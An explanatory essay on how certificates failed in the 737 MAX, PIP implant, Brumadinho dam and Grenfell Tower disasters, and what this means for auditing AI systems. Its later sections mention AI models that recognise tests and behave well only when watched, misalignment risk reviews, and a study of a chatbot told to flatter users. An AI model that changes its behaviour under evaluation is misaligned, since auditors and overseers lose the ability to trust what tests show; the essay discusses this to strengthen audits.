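On 8 March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners by amending its 1967 approval of the original 737. Airlines, pilots and foreign regulators relied on the FAA's decision.

The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which lowered the nose if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

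*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how the FAA missed this danger. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that could move it 2.5 degrees and also worked at low speed. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

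Boeing analysed what would happen if MCAS failed, but did not repeat the analysis for the stronger version. Part of the evidence for the certificate was therefore out of date before the FAA issued the certificate. Boeing replied that it had told regulators about the change many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team that included foreign regulators, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the change.

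By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It kept control of the two safety assessments that dealt with MCAS until the last months before certification, when it delegated their final approval too. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA did not concentrate on MCAS because Boeing had not flagged it as significant.

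On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a stabiliser that moves by itself. The order did not mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of, because the agency thought an unfamiliar name might confuse them in an emergency.

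In a risk estimate finished on 3 December, the FAA predicted that without a correction to MCAS there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft. It still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software, expected by July 2019. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports a Boeing statement that the analysis had led the FAA to decide the aircraft could keep flying if pilots had clearer procedures.

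Some rough arithmetic helps explain the decision. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for seven months add up to roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a second crash before the correction was only about 2 per cent.

But the same rate also made the first crash very unlikely. If the fleet grew steadily to about 240 aircraft in its first 17 months, it had flown for about 170 aircraft-years when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. The estimate implied a less than 2 per cent chance of a crash by then. Either the crash was very bad luck or the estimate was far too low.

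A likely cause was the FAA's assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. Investigators knew of two flights on which MCAS had misfired, Lion Air's fatal flight and the same aircraft's previous flight, on which an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. If half of all crews fail instead of one in 100, the expected rate rises fifty-fold, to about one crash in 190 aircraft-years, and another crash before July becomes more likely than not. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but they were strong evidence against one in 100.

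Boeing also did not share the findings of a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds.

The warning led the FAA to decide soon after the crash that Boeing had to change MCAS, but the agency left the aircraft's permission to fly in place. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that its gaps in testing had not broken any rule, and an FAA draft review the following February found no non-compliance. Both findings concerned whether Boeing had followed the certification process, not whether the aircraft was safe.

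On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Regulators in other countries had relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft for two years, but they now grounded it without waiting for the FAA, which did so later.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed that the process itself was partly at fault. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, but the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS. A later review, summarised by HSToday, found that the FAA's response to the first crash was also consistent with its usual process. But the FAA had not updated its guidance on such decisions for over a decade and lacked data on how pilots react to emergencies.

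Boeing corrected the faults that the FAA (2022) lists, including the dependence on one sensor and the repeated commands. When the FAA approved the MAX again in November 2020, it checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the work. Congress passed a law reforming certification the next month. Some changes have been slow. In mid-2026 the inspector general still listed one recommendation as open, on how the FAA should treat new technology in old aircraft models. A National Academies panel later proposed 13 improvements to the FAA's risk estimates. The FAA would not discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

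### PIP's breast implants

Boeing's engineers left out important information, but the managers of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant maker in the south of France, committed fraud. The company sold implants to some 300,000 women worldwide, and for years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design.

The implants carried the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. To use the mark, PIP had to hire a notified body, a kind of private assessor that the AI Act now also requires for some AI systems. It hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which examined PIP's design documents and certified its quality system, the procedures meant to make every implant match the design. Surgeons and patients could not test the gel themselves, and many would reasonably have assumed that someone had tested it.

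TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They did not examine implants or business records, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before each visit. If staff can always do that, eight visits reveal no more than one. If each surprise visit had an even chance of finding the wrong gel, two in ten years would have a 75 per cent chance of exposing the fraud.

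Warnings came from outside the audit. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected the factory and wrote to PIP about serious problems in how it made saline implants, a different product. Surgeons later reported that PIP's silicone implants ruptured unusually often. A surgeon who sees three ruptures in a year cannot easily tell whether the product is defective or the ruptures are chance, so somebody had to collect the reports before the pattern was clear. French inspectors visited the factory in March 2010, found the industrial silicone and stopped sales.

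Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent by then, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, so she sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that surprise visits, product tests and a proper check of PIP's records could have exposed the company.

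In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to do any of these things, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This gave assessors an incentive not to examine the implants, because doing so might turn up evidence that would oblige them to act.

The Court also confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). French and German courts disagreed. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected every claim. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's case in 2017,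 and French appeal judges found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about what the ruling meant for surprise audits. The European Commission had recommended in 2013 that these take place at least once every three years. The EU's new Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months after the judgment, made them mandatory. Since 2021, notified bodies have had to visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices or of the production process. These visits can be infrequent, but because manufacturers don't know the date, they have to keep the right gel in the factory all the time.

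### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed above the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, killing 270 people. Many of them worked for Vale, which owned the mine, and were in offices and a canteen below the dam.

Brazil required a signed declaration of stability for such dams twice a year. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had signed the latest one for this dam in September 2018. The declaration described the dam simply as stable, but the engineers' calculations had produced a number.

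The number is the factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength available to hold the slope / strength needed to hold it.

A slope fails when the factor drops below 1, so engineers leave a margin above it. The important calculation for this dam concerned liquefaction, in which wet, loose waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers commonly want a factor of at least 1.3 against liquefaction. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) gives TÜV SÜD's result as 1.09. It also calls the water pressure measurements used in the calculation unreliable, and notes that none of the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam had been correctly installed.

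A small margin is much more dangerous when the data are poor. Suppose that the calculated factor has a standard error of 0.1, a figure invented for illustration, and that errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that the true factor is below 1 is then about 0.1 per cent for a result of 1.3 and 18 per cent for a result of 1.09. These are the chances of collapse if something triggers liquefaction, not the chances of collapse in a given year. If an engineer signs "stable" in both cases, the yes-or-no certificate leaves out a more than hundredfold difference in risk.

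The engineers knew the margin was small. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer expected the factor of safety to be below 1.3 and wrote that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign the declaration in that case. Refusing would have stopped work at the mine. After the collapse, TÜV SÜD defended the declaration by saying that it described the dam's condition when it was sent to Vale, and pointed to the detailed report that came with it.

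According to Insurance Journal (2019), that report raised concerns about drainage and recommended measures against liquefaction. Vale therefore had written warnings as well as a document that let it continue. It later stated that the dam "had all its certificates of safety", according to the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks dam failures. The mining regulator was relying largely on the declaration and on what Vale told it. After the collapse, the regulator said that Vale had not properly reported problems at the dam, and that it could have intervened if it had known about them.

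Closer monitoring in the final weeks might not have saved anyone. An expert panel hired by Vale's lawyers found no clear sign in the monitoring data that the dam was about to fail, and concluded that a drilling accident in June 2018, which had caused a leak, did not contribute. The low factor of safety was the warning that mattered, and everyone who read the full report already had it. Even that figure may have been too high. According to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History*, the panel's findings show that standard methods of analysis had consistently overstated the dam's stability.

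Three weeks after the collapse, Vale's board set up the Independent Committee for Extraordinary Advisory on Dam Safety. In the same month, Brazil banned dams of this type, which builders raise in stages on top of the waste, and barred canteens and offices from the area where a flood would arrive too fast for rescue. Brazil later set a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for liquefaction, which an engineer who calculates 1.09 can now cite when refusing to sign.

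### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, spread to the outside wall and reached the top within half an hour. Seventy-two people died. A refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

Arconic, which made the panels, sold them in Britain using a certificate issued in January 2008 by the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certification body. The BBA wrote that the panels could be regarded as Class 0, a British rating for materials on which flames spread slowly across the surface. The rating did not show whether the core would burn, but government guidance accepted it for the outer surface of tall buildings.

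The certificate was also wrong about some of the panels. Builders can rivet the panels flat to a wall or hang them from rails, folded into shallow boxes called cassettes. Cassettes, the form used at Grenfell, did much worse than riveted panels in Arconic's own fire tests, but Arconic did not give the BBA that result. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed how dangerous the cassettes were. It also blamed the BBA for lacking rigour.

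According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, Arconic sent the certificate in April 2014 to Harley, the firm that built the new outer wall, to support the use of the panels. Harley gave it to Rydon, the main contractor, and to Studio E, the architects. The certificate was more than six years old by the time of the refurbishment, and Arconic kept using it until after the fire. The inquiry found that the finished walls did not comply with the building regulations on the spread of fire.

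None of these firms checked the wall properly, and each thought someone else was responsible for the wall's safety. Exova, the fire engineers, wrote in an early report that the refurbishment would not make fire spread more easily over the outside of the building, and that a later version of the report would confirm this. Nobody produced the confirmation or insisted on it. The local authority's building control department then had to approve the plans. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the department should have caught any errors in the design or materials before work started, but it did not.

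The insulation behind the panels shows the difference between a false certificate and a narrow one. Its maker, Celotex, passed a large-scale fire test by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then dishonestly left them out of its description of the wall. But a pass in this kind of test covers only the complete wall tested, and this one had cement cladding. Even an honest pass would not have covered Grenfell, where the same insulation sat behind plastic-filled aluminium.

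Warnings about this type of panel came long before the fire. In 2001 a test for the British government showed how violently it could burn, but officials did not publish the result. Several towers abroad with similar cladding caught fire over the next 15 years. The government could have tightened its guidance but did not do so clearly, and the guidance kept the Class 0 rating. A designer who checked both the guidance and the certificate would have found the same reassuring rating in each.

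England banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise flats in 2018, and later gave a national regulator control over building approvals for high-rise homes. The inquiry recommended that certificates include all the test results that support them, and that manufacturers hand over a product's full test history. With that history, the BBA would have seen the cassette result.

### Which cases show a drop in vigilance

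| Case | What was wrong with the certificate | Did people check less because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Narrow, and partly based on an outdated analysis | Probably, among foreign regulators and airlines before the crashes |
| PIP | False, because of fraud and a weak audit | Little evidence |
| Brumadinho | Arguably false, because of a poor assessment | Not at Vale, but possibly at the regulator |
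| Grenfell Tower | False about cassettes, and narrow | Probably, among designers and contractors |

Grenfell comes closest to the downstream stop described at the beginning, in which people who did not run the tests cut back their own checks. Several firms had a duty to check the panels and had the certificate. But the inquiry found that they did not understand the fire rules well, so they might have checked just as little without it. An inquiry can show that people relied on a certificate, but not what they would have done without one.

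PIP is mainly a case of fraud. Patients could not have tested their implants, so the certificate could not have made them less vigilant, and TÜV Rheinland's checks were weak both before and after each renewal of the certificate. Telling surgeons to be more sceptical would have achieved little, because someone had to open an implant to detect the fraud.

Vale knew about the low factor of safety before anyone signed the declaration, so the declaration did not mislead the company. It served as permission to keep the mine open while Vale's engineers worked on the problem. If certificates work this way, better wording will not help much, because the holder already understands the risk. Sending the regulator the factor of safety itself would help more.

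The FAA was also attentive after the Lion Air crash, and its engineers estimated the danger within five weeks. Its mistake was to treat an estimate that depended on a guess about pilots as good enough to keep the MAX flying. The findings of compliance may have made that easier to accept, but nobody has shown that the FAA would have grounded the aircraft without them.

### Certified products that did not fail

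Four disasters cannot show how often certificates fail, because inquiries examine products that killed people and not the much larger number that worked. Every airliner needs a certificate, so every airliner that crashes has one, even if certification prevents 99 crashes in every 100. In 2017, the year the FAA approved the MAX, no large passenger jet anywhere had a fatal crash, and nobody held an inquiry to find out how much of that was due to certification.

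The cases are also not a random sample of failures. They are famous because many people died and because investigators could obtain emails, test results and sworn testimony. A certificate that slightly raised the rate of minor injuries across a thousand products would not lead to an inquiry, although it might do more harm in total.

The same selection affects warnings. After a disaster, investigators search hundreds of thousands of pages and find an engineer who was worried. Suppose that one product in 1,000 fails disastrously, and that someone sent a worried email about 90 per cent of the products that fail and 5 per cent of those that don't. Among 1,000 products, about 51 will have prompted a worried email, and only one of those will fail. A company that withdrew a product after every such email would withdraw about 50 safe ones for each dangerous one.

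However, checking a warning costs far less than withdrawing a product. If each check costs $100,000 and a disaster costs $1 billion, it is worth checking all 51 warnings even if a check finds the fault only half the time, because the checks cost about $5 million in total and prevent an expected loss of about $450 million. Hindsight bias is a weaker defence of the FAA's decision in December 2018, because the FAA already knew of a crash, its cause and a fault in every aircraft of the type.

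The four cases show in detail how a fault can get past an assessor and stay hidden, so an AI auditor can check for the same routes. They can't show how well certificates work. To learn that, researchers need to compare certified and uncertified products, or count failures among all certified ones, as the studies of workplace injuries and FDA recalls did.

### What carries over to AI

The redesign of MCAS resembles an ordinary AI update. A team makes a component more powerful late in development, after someone else has finished the safety analysis, and describes the change as an extension of something familiar. AI developers do this when they give a tested chatbot permission to send emails or spend money. An assessor can guard against it by recording which version of the system each piece of evidence came from and rejecting any analysis older than the current version.

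Assessors of AI also depend on what the developer chooses to show them. Arconic's missing cassette result is a more serious version of the selective reporting on Chatbot Arena. The remedy for both is to demand every result, including failures.

Surprise visits are less useful for auditing AI systems. Staff at PIP needed notice to hide the evidence, but a language model that recognises a test can change its behaviour immediately. An auditor who arrives unannounced and runs an obvious test may therefore still see only good behaviour. Examining a random sample of what the model did for real customers would be a closer equivalent to opening an implant.

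AI developers can update their products much faster than Boeing could fix the MAX, which reduces some risks and increases others. The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months in the United States, costing Boeing around $20 billion. An AI developer can often switch off a feature or return to an earlier version within hours, so it has less excuse for leaving a dangerous system running while it prepares a correction. But if it releases a new version every month, after 20 months it will be 20 versions past the one that was certified. It can also send a fault to all its customers on the same day, whereas MCAS caused a crash only when a sensor on a particular aircraft failed.

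A larger difference is that AI failures leave poor records. Airliners carry flight recorders, and governments investigate every fatal crash, so the FAA knew about the faulty sensor and MCAS within days. If each failure has a probability *q* of being recognised and reported, the first report comes, on average, at failure number 1/*q*. For an airliner crash, *q* is practically 1. If only one in 200 applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects discovers and reports the mistake, the tool will have wrongly rejected about 200 people by the first report, and the regulator may dismiss that report as a one-off.

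AI assessors have one advantage over the BBA, which could not burn a thousand towers, and the FAA, which could not put every crew through a real emergency. With access to a system, they can copy it and run it through a million cases, including rare combinations of faults, for much less than the price of one full-scale fire test. This would not help with a model that can detect tests, or with harm that depends on how people use the system. But an AI assessor would have little excuse for leaving a simple failure untested, as Boeing did when it certified the MAX without analysing how the redesigned MCAS would respond to one bad sensor.

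## Writing certificates that state their limits and expire

Better wording might have helped at Grenfell Tower, where the British Board of Agrément could have limited its fire rating to the form of panel whose test results it had seen. It would not have exposed the fraud at PIP. Assessors of AI systems also have to choose what to put on a certificate and when it should expire. Each feature they add has a drawback, and some features achieve nothing unless people read them.

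### Two ways to describe the same test

Suppose a company sells TriageAid, an invented AI model that suggests how urgently each patient in an emergency department needs a doctor. An assessor tests it and writes:

> We certify that TriageAid is a safe, accurate and unbiased AI solution for emergency departments.

The statement doesn't name a version, a test or a group of patients, so a hospital could take it to cover next year's release, or a children's ward. With the same test results, the assessor could have written this instead:

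| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Object | TriageAid 4.2.1, with the settings file of 2 March 2026 |
| Use | Suggests one of five urgency levels for an adult patient. A triage nurse sees the suggestion and decides. |
| Test | We ran the model on records of 6,000 visits to two English hospitals in 2025. |
| Pass mark | The model must put at least 85 per cent of patients who needed intensive care within a day in the top two levels. |
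| Result | It did so for 276 of 300 (92 per cent, margin of error 88 to 95). Among patients over 80, it did so for 50 of 60 (83 per cent, margin of error 72 to 91). It put 31 per cent of all patients in the top two levels. |
| Not tested | Children and pregnant patients, because we had too few records. Resistance to hacking, because the company refused access. Whether nurses catch the model's mistakes, because we used past records. |
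| End | 31 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model or settings file |

Without the last figure in the "Result" row, a hospital could not rule out that TriageAid passed by rating nearly everybody urgent. The average alone would also have hidden the weaker result for patients over 80. The test included only 60 of them, too few to show whether the model reaches the pass mark for that group, so a hospital in a retirement town should run its own test before using TriageAid.

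The assessor explains why each gap exists, because a shortage of children's records is bad luck, but a company that refuses a security test may have something to hide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors list exclusions with reasons and draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. It also warns against treating a company's safest product as typical. A developer may run previews for business partners, versions adapted for one customer and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and any of these could be riskier than the system the auditor examined.

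No assessor can list everything left untested, and one who chooses what to list can leave out embarrassing items. A standard list for all triage models would make it obvious if an assessor left the security row blank. But hospitals may then stop worrying about faults that aren't on the list.

An honest scope statement is also harder to sell, because a company choosing between assessors will prefer the one-sentence version. A certification scheme therefore has to require the longer statement from every assessor it recognises.

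### How sure the auditor is

Two auditors can examine the same property of the same system and deserve very different amounts of trust, because one spent three weeks on it and the other spent a year. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Each level gives auditors more access than the one below.

| Level | Time | Access | Example of a conclusion |
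|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, past incidents, and interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. |
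| AAL-3, high | Several years | The models' inner workings, training data, and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, and several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them. |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything the tests can't check. Standard tests would reveal some dangerous abilities, but the auditor would miss anything the company deliberately hid. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

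An AAL-2 audit costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence and checks that the audited model is the one customers use, which outsiders usually can't confirm. This is enough to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still has to assume that the samples are typical and that nobody at the company is practising an elaborate deception.

An AAL-3 assessment should expose most concealment, and someone other than the audited company would have to pay for it. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each government expects the other to cheat. An assessment at either level could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was in use, and the paper's earliest guesses were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading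 ones. Several of its contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

The levels help a buyer who knows what to worry about. Someone who suspects that a developer is hiding a dangerous system, for example, should ask for more than an AAL-1 pass.

A higher level means that the auditor is surer of the conclusion, which could be that the safeguards are terrible. Less careful buyers may assume it means a safer company. Buyers of computer security have faced this problem for decades with the Common Criteria, an international scheme with seven levels of evaluation. Windows 2000 reached the fourth level in 2002, but against requirements that assumed users were not hostile and attacks were casual. Microsoft kept issuing security patches for it for years. A level is therefore useful only with a scope statement.

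### Agreeing that the risk is low

An assessor can also agree with a favourable conclusion and explain why it should give little reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low, but also listed ways this rating could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

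METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

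These reasons affect how long the conclusion will hold. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is misaligned in a way tests miss, and a 1 per cent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.2 per cent. If a more capable successor has a 30 per cent chance of being able to cause one, the risk rises to 6 per cent, 30 times as high, even though the safeguards are just as good. These figures are invented, but they show why a rating of "low" without the reasons for it is a poor guide to the next model's risk.

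The doubt about detection matters too, because a rating that a dangerous model would probably also have received is weak evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues also state the terms of their work. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because outsiders can't tell how many other reviews a company has blocked.

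METR has also published unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

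Redactions are a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgement, but they still can't check that judgement.

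In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verification is premature because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. This would make a certificate much longer and useless to a busy buyer, but it would help the few experts the buyer might consult.

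### When a certificate should lapse

A fixed term is the simplest kind of expiry, since nobody has to notice a change for it to take effect. It is also crude, because two years may be too long for a chatbot that changes monthly and needlessly short for a device that never changes. Some products would go through dozens of versions within the four- and five-year limits in the EU's AI Act.

A certificate's term should at least start on the date of the test. METR's October review was published 97 days after the date Anthropic's report applied to, so a reader who went by the publication date would think the finding was about three months more recent than it was. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers, avoids this by giving the assessment dates at the top.

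A certificate can also lapse when the conditions behind it change. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record these conditions for each conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings, and to downgrade the conclusion automatically when one of them changes materially. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change has to be. Auditors will have more reviews than they can handle if every altered setting counts, but if only a new model counts, a developer can give the old one access to customers' bank accounts and keep the certificate.

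Sometimes a system stays the same and only people's knowledge of it changes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic discovered a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then gave chemical and biological risks a worse rating than before. A rule triggered only by new versions would have missed this, so the discovery of a serious fault needs to be a trigger too.

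The FDA has a way to approve some changes before they happen. Normally, the maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three things in the plan:

1. a description of the changes the maker intends to make
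2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without applying again. TriageAid's maker might plan to retrain the model every three months on data from recent patients, and to replace the old version only if the new one still finds at least 92 per cent of the urgent cases in a fixed set of records. A version that sent patients home without a nurse's decision would change the device's intended use and need a new review.

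This suits AI well because the regulator examines the update method once rather than every update. The protocol also has to limit the number of attempts or require new records, so that the maker can't keep trying candidates until one passes by luck.

Anthropic argued that its finding of very low sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Extending an assessment this way saves work on minor releases, but somebody must decide whether each new model falls within the scope, and the developer has an interest in deciding that it does.

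### Security fixes that have to wait

Recertification can make a product less safe if it delays repairs. American government agencies have to use encryption software validated under a scheme called FIPS 140. The validation applies to one exact version, so if a developer fixes a bug, the new version is not validated until it has gone through the scheme too. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced a bug in its validated version and said that they did not plan to correct it, partly because changing a validated module took considerable expense and effort. This bug was harmless. It stopped one distrusted random-number generator from working at all, which suggested that nobody was using it. But a future bug left unfixed for the same reason might do harm.

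Even a mistaken belief that a fix requires recertification can delay it. The FDA has had to tell device makers and hospitals that it does not usually need to review changes made solely to strengthen a device's cybersecurity.

A developer that pays for a retest with every release has a reason to save up its fixes and release them together. If a retest costs *R*, the developer writes *n* fixes a year, and the lack of each fix does harm at a rate of *h* a year, the cheapest interval between releases, in years, is

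√(2*R* / *nh*).

If a developer makes 12 fixes a year and each missing fix causes $60,000 of harm a year, a $10,000 retest leads to a release every two months. A $90,000 retest leads to one every six months, and the average fix waits three months instead of one. A developer that bears only a quarter of the harm will wait twice as long between releases in either case.

The obvious remedy is to let security fixes go out at once and retest them within, say, 30 days, while a public register lists the certificate as provisional. But a hurried patch can break something else, and a company may call a larger change a security fix to get it out early. A scheme can limit this abuse by withdrawing the fast route from companies that misuse it.

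### Grades and pass marks

At Brumadinho, the regulator would have learned more from a grade or a number than it did from a yes-or-no declaration. Pass marks also weaken the incentive to improve. If the pass mark is 85 per cent, a developer that scores 86 gets no better certificate by reaching 95.

However, readers may use the numbers to make comparisons that the test can't support. Suppose TriageAid finds 92 per cent of urgent patients and a rival finds 90, with 300 urgent patients in each test. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 39 per cent of the time by chance alone, so a hospital might pay more for a model that is no better.

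Grades go out of date as well. Manufacturers improved their fridges and washing machines so much that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ to its energy label, then returned to a stricter scale from A to G in 2021. A fixed grade for resisting attacks on AI would probably go out of date faster, since the attacks improve too.

In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed an AI label modelled on the energy label to 16 people, most of whom had practical experience with AI. The label summarised a model's performance and resource use, and most of their praise was for its simplicity. One software developer said it "helps me to land on a decision immediately". A quick decision is convenient when choosing between two image classifiers, but it is also the point at which someone stops examining the system. Others misunderstood parts of the label or wanted more detail,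 and Fischer and colleagues suggest interactive labels that let each reader choose how much to see.

The best-known evidence that grades protect people has not held up. Los Angeles introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) credited them with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the result disappeared with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and admissions later fell in a similar way in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

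A certificate can give both a pass and the number behind it, as TriageAid's does. The pass is enough for a purchasing officer who only needs to rule products out. The number is more useful to a regulator or an engineer, who can respond with more testing if the margin is thin.

### Whether people heed the caveats

Labels that praise an AI system can raise trust in it, so warning labels might make people more careful. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute with somebody. Each person discussed the dispute with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and it gave eight replies.

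One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, everyone rated the chatbot and how far they thought they had been in the right, and answered questions about apologising or otherwise repairing the relationship.

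| Change compared with no label, in standard deviations | AI only | Warning | Warning and harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief in its objectivity | no significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05, not significant | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
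| Willingness to repair the dispute | +0.03, not significant | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

People thought a little less of the chatbot after a warning, but the chatbot persuaded them about as much as it did without one. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warning labels could give a false sense of protection. Legislators who require them might believe they had dealt with the problem.

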